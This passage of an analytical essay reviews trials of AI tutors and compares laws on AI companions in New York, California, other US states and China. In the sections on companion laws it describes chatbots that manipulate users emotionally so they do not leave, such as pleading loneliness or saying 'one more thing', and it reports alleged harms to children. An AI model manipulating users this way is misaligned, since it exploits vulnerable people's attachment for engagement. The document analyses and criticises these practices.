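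Oreopoulos and Low ran the longest of these trials, in remedial math sessions at 18 Tennessee middle schools. Some grades used Khan Academy's practice problems with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, and others continued with their usual work. The gains were small and similar to those other researchers have found from Khan Academy without AI, so Khanmigo may have added little.

| Trial | Students | Length | Compared with | Result |
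|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 7,200 | One term per course | Courses that got AI later | Exam scores 0.32 SD higher |
| Liu and colleagues | 2,379 | One semester | Sections of the same course without the assistant | Grades 0.37 SD lower |
| Oreopoulos and Low | About 2,500 | Two years | Usual remedial math | Test scores 0.06 to 0.08 SD higher per year |
| Chung and colleagues | 770 | Five months | Same AI tutor, fixed order of problems | Exam scores 0.15 SD higher |
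| Contractor and Reyes | 211 | Up to 35 minutes | Studying without AI | Test scores 0.21 SD higher a week later |
| Northcutt and colleagues | 2,383 | One hour | Human tutor; no tutor | 0.6 points lower than with a human, 6.2 higher than with none |

SD stands for standard deviations. The Maryland assistant and the ChatGPT account that Contractor and Reyes provided both ran on GPT-4o. Newer models might do better, but they could also do more of the students' work for them.

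### Who gains if the pupil keeps asking

A good tutor tries to become unnecessary. Suppose a girl asks an AI tutor 20 questions a week in September and five a week in December, because she has learned to check her own work. If the company charges ten cents a question, its weekly income from her falls from $2 to 50 cents. If her school pays for an annual license instead, the company's income stays the same and it spends less on computing.

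Khanmigo cost about $15 per pupil per year in the Tennessee trial, however often pupils used it. This pricing gives the company no direct reward for making pupils dependent on the tutor, but a district may still consider usage when deciding whether to renew. Pupils use a tutor less when they no longer need help and also when they have given up, and a company that wants to keep the contract has reason to prevent both.

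Family subscriptions may create worse incentives. A parent sees finished homework, and a tired child wants it finished, so an app that supplies answers can please both of them without teaching anything. The Turkish pupils' overconfidence suggests the child might not notice the lack of learning. But none of these trials compared tutors sold in different ways, so it is still unknown how much the method of payment matters.

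Companies can reduce dependence by designing tutors to withhold answers, as Khan Academy's Khanmigo does, but pupils may then ignore the tutors. In Tennessee, 96% of pupils tried Khanmigo, but the median pupil wrote to it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Many of the others were bare answers, clicks on suggested prompts or replies like "idk." In January 2026, Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically, but this had no detectable effect on how often pupils wrote to it.

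These pupils were hardly dependent on Khanmigo. Dependence seems more likely with tools that do the work for pupils. The Turkish experiment found that pupils became less able to work unaided, as we'd expect, but it didn't test whether they found the chatbot hard to give up. A pupil who can't get an answer from Khanmigo can ask ChatGPT instead, so a company that withholds answers for good reasons risks losing pupils to one that gives them.

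Withholding answers can also go too far. Human tutors in the British trial often stepped in because the AI kept asking pupils to explain answers they had already got right. Schools should therefore check whether pupils need less help over time and still do well without it. Oreopoulos and Low mention a smaller experiment in which AI help made pupils more likely to get the next question right, but its effect on a test a week later was small and uncertain.

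### Helping a tutor or replacing one

AI can also advise a human tutor while the pupil still talks to a person. *Research Notes*, from Stanford's SCALE Initiative, describes a 2024 trial of Tutor CoPilot, which suggested three replies that a tutor could use, edit or regenerate. The researchers assigned 1,000 elementary pupils to tutors with or without it. Pupils whose tutors had CoPilot were four percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was up to nine points for those with weaker or less experienced tutors. Tutors with CoPilot more often asked pupils to explain their thinking and relied less on generic encouragement.

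In the British trial, the AI wrote the messages and a human tutor supervised. Pupils then solved the first problem on the next topic 66% of the time, compared with 61% after a session with a human tutor alone. The true difference could be anywhere from slightly negative to 12 percentage points. 82% of the tutors said the AI was most useful for letting them support several pupils at once. If a tutor can supervise three conversations, a school can offer three times as much tutoring with the same staff, or the same amount with a third as many tutors.

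Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *Access is Not Enough*, tested the opposite division of labor. An AI platform taught reading, while a person checked in with a small group, encouraged them and fixed technical problems. In one district, middle school students filled this role. Pupils with this support read 71% to 80% more stories than pupils working alone, even though the check-ins took up part of each session. But pupils working alone averaged only about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, so the increase amounted to very little reading. Reading scores didn't improve. The trials suggest that a person's attention can motivate pupils, but too few pupils used the platform enough to show what it could teach.

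The math tutor Goblins tries to make use of pupils' existing relationship with their teacher. The teacher chooses the problems, and Goblins talks to pupils through a cartoon avatar of the teacher. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that half of 6,000 pupils in an Arizona district solved at least two problems a week. Those pupils scored higher in math than similar pupils who used it less, but they may have been more motivated. Jing Liu, who led both this study and the Maryland trial, suspects that the avatar made pupils want to use the tutor. If he's right, pupils care about their conversations with the company's software because of a teacher who isn't taking part. Comparing the teacher's avatar with a stranger's would test this, and would provide better evidence about the identity condition than most experiments with companions.

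### Pupils and their teachers

At Maryland, students who used the assistant were more likely than nonusers in the same classes to say they asked their instructors fewer questions. In Li's trial, six of the 25 instructors noticed changes in how students sought human help, and one said that fewer came to office hours. One student was glad not to have to go to office hours "for every single minuscule question." This saves time, but asking a small question may be how a shy student first gets to know a professor.

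Evidence on motivation and attendance is mixed. Recorded participation in online coursework fell by 0.90 standard deviations at Maryland, while Li and colleagues found no significant change in engagement or satisfaction. In Tennessee, pupils attended 94% of remedial sessions with or without Khanmigo. Those sessions were compulsory, so attendance is weak evidence of whether pupils wanted to be there.

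Students and teachers report different effects of AI in schools. In the Center for Democracy & Technology's *CDT Survey Research Finds Use of AI in K-12 Schools*, half of students agreed that using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teacher. *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) reports that 64% of American teachers who used AI said it freed time for the parts of the job that matter most to them. Both findings could be true if teachers use AI to plan lessons and spend the time they save with students, while students mainly notice the hours they spend on a screen.

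Teachers' use of AI can also affect pupils directly. *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) describes one of the first randomized trials of AI in teaching, in which students found AI-assisted classes less interesting, enjoyable and important. The harm was greatest with weaker instructors, according to the version republished by The Hechinger Report (2026). With Tutor CoPilot, by contrast, the pupils of weaker tutors gained most. Weaker teachers may benefit from advice on what to ask a pupil next but do worse when AI takes over more of their work, although the two trials differed in too many ways to establish this.

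### Who gets a human teacher

For a pupil without a tutor, using AI costs far less than hiring one. Northcutt and colleagues put the going rate for a human GRE tutor at $75 an hour, while the cheapest AI model they tested cost about seven cents a session. Schools face a similar price gap. According to Oreopoulos and Low, intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars per pupil per year and typically raises scores by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations.

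Suppose a district has $30,000. It could buy human tutoring for ten pupils at $3,000 each or Khanmigo licenses for 2,000. If tutoring raises each pupil's score by 0.3 standard deviations and a license raises it by 0.07, the total gains are:

10 × 0.3 = 3

2,000 × 0.07 = 140

The licenses do much better on this measure. But the Tennessee pupils used Khanmigo in small groups that a teacher or specialist was already supervising, and the $15 didn't include that person's salary. In the totals, a small gain also counts the same whether the pupil is slightly behind or can barely add.

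The pupils who most need help may get the least from AI. In Robinson's trials, the pupils who used the reading platform tended to be higher achievers. At Maryland, the estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large among students whose parents hadn't gone to college. Oreopoulos and Low found no clear differences between groups, but their estimates were only precise enough to rule out large ones.

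Human teaching could also become something mainly richer families buy. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) reports that many districts want tutoring that costs less than hiring people. Satz's worry about officials who can buy private alternatives applies here too, since a school board member who pays for her son's tutor may not notice when the district replaces its tutors with software. Some schools are resisting. LA School Report quotes one district telling its teachers that extra help for struggling pupils "has to come from a human teacher."

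According to CSBA's *AI’s risks and benefits according to teachers and students*, higher-income parents in the Center for Democracy & Technology's survey reported more AI use by their children, so richer families don't seem to be avoiding AI so far. These families can afford both AI and a human tutor, so the division may be between children who have both and children who have only AI. None of the trials measured whether schools employed fewer people after buying AI tutors.

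Oreopoulos and Low conclude that human attention may be the "key ingredient" in personalized learning. A district that agreed could use cheap software for practice and reserve its human tutors for pupils who benefit little from the software. Within weeks, the district could see from the software's records which pupils were making mistakes and never asking for help.

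## Laws on how companionship may be sold

A school district that buys thousands of licenses can bargain with the seller over what the software does. An individual who subscribes to a companion app has to accept the company's terms or go without it, so any other conditions must come from law. The legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin argued that legislatures have options between banning a sale and leaving it unregulated.

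In *Market-Inalienability*, Radin (1987) discusses things bound up with who a person is, such as their work, home or sexuality. She thinks these would be safe from the market in an ideal world, but in the actual world, banning their sale can hurt the people the ban is meant to protect. Selling sex may harm a poor woman, but if the law stops her, she is still poor and may end up in a job she likes even less. Radin calls this the double bind.

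Radin would ease this problem through incomplete commodification, which permits a sale but regulates it to protect its noncommercial side. She would decriminalize prostitution but prohibit pimping, recruitment and probably advertising. A woman could then earn a living from prostitution, but nobody could build an industry around persuading others to join her. Radin reasons that an exchange can mean something to the people in it that its price doesn't express, and that a society can recognize this by restricting the market.

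With AI companions, the buyer is in the double bind. A ban would take away a lonely woman's comfort, while an unregulated market might let a company profit from her loneliness. It is also less clear what the law should protect. If no relationship is being sold, the law can't protect a friendship between her and the character, but it could protect her trust and her ties to other people. Radin wouldn't protect every attachment, since people can be involved with things "too much, or in the wrong way," and she thinks each case needs a moral judgment.

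Governments can regulate what companies disclose, how companions behave, who may use them and how companies earn money from them. The table compares three governments that have regulated some of these things.

| Kind of rule | New York's 2026 law | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | No suggesting to minors that the chatbot is human | Disclosure where users might be misled; break reminders for known minors | Disclosure to everyone; a reminder after every two hours of continuous use |
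| Design | No flattery, emotional appeals or simulated feelings for minors | Crisis protocols; time limits and parental alerts for minors | No inducing dependence or obstructing exit, at any age |
| Who may use it | Companies must check that users are adults before offering the barred features | Minors may use companions, with safeguards | No virtual partners or relatives for minors |
| How the seller may earn | No limits, but a court can take profits from violations | An April 2026 draft restricted advertising and the sale of children's data | Parents can limit spending; sharing chats with third parties generally requires consent |

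### New York's twelve features

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) prohibits companies from providing twelve "unsafe AI companion features" to anyone under 18. It applies to any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses," which includes ChatGPT as well as Replika. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

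Under this law, a chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it is human, is alive or has human emotions. It may not claim a personal or professional relationship with the minor, or act as an authority figure. It may not offer personal opinions, make emotional appeals, flatter the minor, ask unprompted questions about feelings, or use personal or health information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours before. The law also bars sexual material, promotion of suicide or drug abuse, encouragement of secrecy or isolation, deception about the chatbot's mechanical nature, and replies that put engagement ahead of the company's safety guardrails. The attorney general may add other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors.

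None of the twelve mentions discouraging a user from leaving, although companion apps often do this. Suppose a 15-year-old says good night and the character answers that it will be lonely without her. That reply breaks the rule on human emotions and probably the one on emotional appeals. But if the character says it has one more thing to tell her, it hasn't claimed a feeling or flattered her. The rule on engagement might not apply either if the company has no guardrail about goodbyes for the reply to override. This tactic kept people longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, yet the law seems to cover it less well than clingy replies.

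The rule on flattery is hard to apply because the law doesn't define flattery. A good tutoring chatbot would give some praise to a pupil who finally solves an equation. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, who wonders "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins."

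The rule on memory could have worse effects. If a boy tells a chatbot on Monday that he has stopped eating, the new law bars the chatbot from using that information on Tuesday, even to detect that he is getting worse. An older New York law still requires companies to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts, but the new law makes no exception for remembering them. A safety exception would fix this without letting a character remember a child's secrets to seem like a friend.

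The law applies regardless of price, so a volunteer who gave away a companion program could be an "operator" under it, just as Luka could. It therefore comes closer to removing companionship from a product for minors than to regulating how companies sell companionship.

Money does come into the penalties. The attorney general can ask a court to take away profits from a violation, order the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data, and impose up to $25,000 per violation. Suppose a barred feature earns a company $1 million and the attorney general has one chance in five of catching it. Losing the profit would cost the company $200,000 on average, so the feature would still be worth keeping. With an additional penalty of F, breaking the law stops paying only if

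0.2 × ($1 million + F) > $1 million

F therefore has to exceed $4 million, which would take more than 160 violations at the maximum penalty. The law doesn't specify whether each message, each child or each feature counts as a violation, so much will depend on how courts count them.

### California's three attempts

California began with SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025. It requires companies to disclose that a companion is AI whenever a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have protocols against producing suicide or self-harm content, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*. Companies must also remind users they know to be minors every three hours to take a break. The bill originally required companies to avoid addictive tricks and unpredictable rewards, StateScoop reported. Legislators dropped that requirement, which, of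 the bill's provisions, would have come closest to addressing how companies keep users.

A second bill that year, AB 1064, would have barred companies from offering companions to children if the companies could foresee certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. The California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064* (2025) records that the Senate first narrowed the bill, removing some provisions and kinds of software that had drawn opposition. Newsom still vetoed it because he feared it could amount to a total ban for minors. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes that he promised to help develop another bill the next year.

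That bill was SB 1119, which Newsom signed on September 10, 2026. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that it sets time limits for minors and requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies that fail to act could be liable. Levy says they must also assess risks to children and submit to independent audits. The law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager whose family says a chatbot played a role in his suicide.

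An April 2026 version also prohibited advertising and the sale, sharing and use of children's private information, according to the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks (2026). Such restrictions would give a company one less reason to encourage a lonely girl to talk about her loneliness.

California and New York disagree about what makes an AI companion safe for teenagers. California allows a character that seems to care about a 16-year-old if the company manages the risks and limits the time. New York objects to the simulated caring itself. California's approach makes sense if the main dangers are overuse and crises. New York's makes more sense if even a companion that avoids those problems can teach teenagers the wrong things about friendship. This last danger is plausible, but there is less evidence for it.

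### Laws in twelve states

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the companion laws that twelve states had passed by September 1, 2026, before New York and California added new ones. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

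All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to AI and to refer people who express suicidal thoughts to help. All but Rhode Island's law and New York's older one also give minors extra protection. Companies in these ten states generally have to take reasonable measures to block sexual content, provide parental controls and avoid manipulating minors emotionally. They also have to avoid manipulative ways of increasing engagement, such as points and rewards. According to Just Security, Oregon and Washington restrict messages in which a companion acts abandoned, but only for minors.

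Connecticut adopted the idea behind California's vetoed bill. Its law forbids a company from offering minors a companion if it could reasonably foresee that the companion is capable of certain harmful interactions. Under another state's law, a company might comply by showing that it tried to prevent harmful replies, but in Connecticut it may have to keep the product from minors if such replies remain foreseeable. Because language models can produce almost anything, a strict reading could bar companies from offering most companions to minors.

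Some differences between state laws could make it hard for companies to comply with all of them. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require companies to do more for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. Detecting repeated signs may require memory of earlier conversations, which New York's new law restricts for minors.

For adults, these laws mostly require sellers to be honest and to provide help in an emergency. A notice does little for someone with dementia, and none of the protections for minors covers adults who can't understand what they are using.

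### China's rule against designing for dependence

China regulates companions for adults too. Its Interim Measures, which five government bodies issued on April 10, 2026, took effect on July 15. They apply to services that imitate a person's personality and communication style and provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants and education that don't involve such interaction. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's Japanese translation of the full text, shows that the measures address dependence directly.

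Article 8 forbids pandering to users so much that it induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. It also forbids manipulating users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests, which might include some purchases. Article 10 bars companies from making it a goal of the service to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce dependence.

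Both articles would be hard to enforce. City-Yuwa's translation of Article 8 suggests that regulators must show damage to relationships as well as dependence, whereas in Just Security's reading either is enough. If regulators must show both, they will struggle, since even year-long studies haven't established that companions cause people to lose contact with others. Article 10 applies to a company's goals, and few companies would write down that they want to replace a customer's friends. A company could also replace them without intending to.

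The more specific rules look easier to enforce. Article 19 requires a company to stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave, and forbids it to obstruct the exit by continuing the conversation. This seems to cover a companion that says "one more thing" as well as one that pleads, and it protects adults. Article 18 requires a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. Article 16 lets users copy their chat records, and Article 20 requires notice, where possible, before a service closes, though it doesn't say how far ahead.

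The Measures are stricter for minors. Companies may not offer them virtual partners or relatives, and need a parent's consent to offer other emotional services to children under 14. Parents must be able to block particular characters and limit spending. The Measures encourage companies to develop companionship for older people, provided that they offer guidance on healthy use and display clear risk warnings.

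Fines are small. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the highest at about $30,000, for violations that endanger life or health and cause actual harm. At $9.99 a month, 250 subscribers would pay that much in a year. Regulators can also order a company to stop providing the service, which is a much more serious threat. Companies must submit a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, and app stores must check that they have.

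The largest companies responded by shutting down the characters that users had built while keeping their general assistants. ByteDance did this on Doubao, which has about 345 million monthly users, and Alibaba did it on Qwen, which has about 166 million. Just Security reports that some people lost characters modeled on dead relatives, while some parents of young children were relieved. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its dedicated companion app, so some may have moved from a general assistant to a product that depends more on their attachment. Smaller companion apps kept running.

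### Europe, Congress and the courts

The European Union has no law specifically about companions. Since February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited certain manipulative AI systems and systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Both prohibitions apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A companion that begged a suicidal user not to leave might meet that standard, but one that kept people up for an extra half hour probably wouldn't. In November 2025, the European Parliament passed a nonbinding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions and social media, with access from 13 if parents agree. The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with dark patterns and addictive design.

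US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. A year later, Levy described Congress as doing little to regulate AI, while President Trump was warning states not to regulate it themselves.

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test companion chatbots for safety and how they earn money from users' engagement. After nearly a year, the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action, according to Just Security.

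In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults in violation of state consumer protection laws. No court has ruled on these allegations. If the states win, companies that sell to adults will have to worry about older laws that don't mention companions. Under those laws, a court could find that a paid product misled its buyers without deciding whether a person can be friends with a chatbot.

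### Objections to the new rules

To protect minors, companies have to check everyone's age, including adults'. New York won't let a company accept a user's word that she is an adult. The company must offer more than one method of checking, including at least one that needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company. It must then delete the information it collected, with narrow exceptions. These precautions are sensible, but some adults who confide in a chatbot about an affair or an illness will still hesitate to prove their age to it. Checks can also fail, as in China, where apps can use the national ID system but children can get around it by registering with an adult's details.

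The free speech objection is strongest against New York's rule on opinions. A 16-year-old who asks whether her poem is good may get a more guarded answer because the state has forbidden the chatbot to present a view as its own. A company could argue that this censors a conversation, and the state could reply that it is regulating how a product behaves toward children, as it might regulate a toy. American courts haven't settled the question. In May 2025, the judge in the Florida case against Character.AI declined at an early stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and the case ended in a settlement.

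Restrictions could also cut off people whom companions help. Just Security cites a study in which nearly one in five American adolescents and young adults had used chatbots for mental health advice, and about 92% of those users found it helpful. Their satisfaction doesn't prove that the advice was good, but some of them may have had nobody else to ask. New York would still let a teenager ask a chatbot for help, and losing replies that claim to feel the teenager's pain probably matters little if the advice stays available. Adults in China lost more. Instead of working out what the law allowed, companies removed characters that adults had chosen as companions.

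Large companies may prefer laws with convenient exemptions. The California Chamber of Commerce and technology trade associations opposed AB 1064, according to Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, and the Senate's amendments limited the bill to a newly defined category of companion chatbots. Many state laws similarly cover only systems that act like people and sustain a relationship. A narrow definition exempts ordinary software, but it can leave people unprotected if they fall in love with a general assistant, as several people in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* did. New York's law handles this better because it exempts customer service and research tools only if they can't respond on other subjects. A company therefore can't escape the law by calling a chatbot an assistant.

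OpenAI supported SB 1119, saying that the law combined strong protections with continued access to useful tools. OpenAI can afford audits and age checks more easily than a small competitor can. If the cost drives small companies out, users will have fewer alternatives when a large company changes their companion.

### Rules that would affect revenue

Most of these laws regulate what companions do and leave companies free to choose how to charge, so they would apply equally to the free companion that a volunteer wrote for a widower. Radin's approach to prostitution instead restricts the people who profit from organizing and promoting the sale.

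The rules that affect revenue mostly concern minors. China lets parents limit their children's spending, and several states restrict points and rewards that keep children coming back. China's restriction on sharing chats with third parties also protects adults, but a company could still use the chats itself to choose advertisements. None of the enacted rules described here caps the price of a companion, forbids charging by the message or stops a character from encouraging an adult to subscribe.

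A legislature could ban all advertising in companion apps. That could remove an incentive to keep users talking for longer than is good for them. But few users pay for these apps. If companies responded by closing their free tiers, people who couldn't pay would lose their companions, and the law would have created another version of Radin's double bind.

A narrower rule could forbid companies to target advertisements using what users confide, and forbid characters to promote products or subscriptions. HiWaifu could still show a video advertisement before each chat, so a user without money could still talk to her character. The company would still want her to open the app often, but it would no longer earn more because she had mentioned her divorce. Legislators could also require companies that charge per message to offer a flat monthly price, so that a user who quarreled with her companion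 wouldn't have to pay for each attempt to make up.
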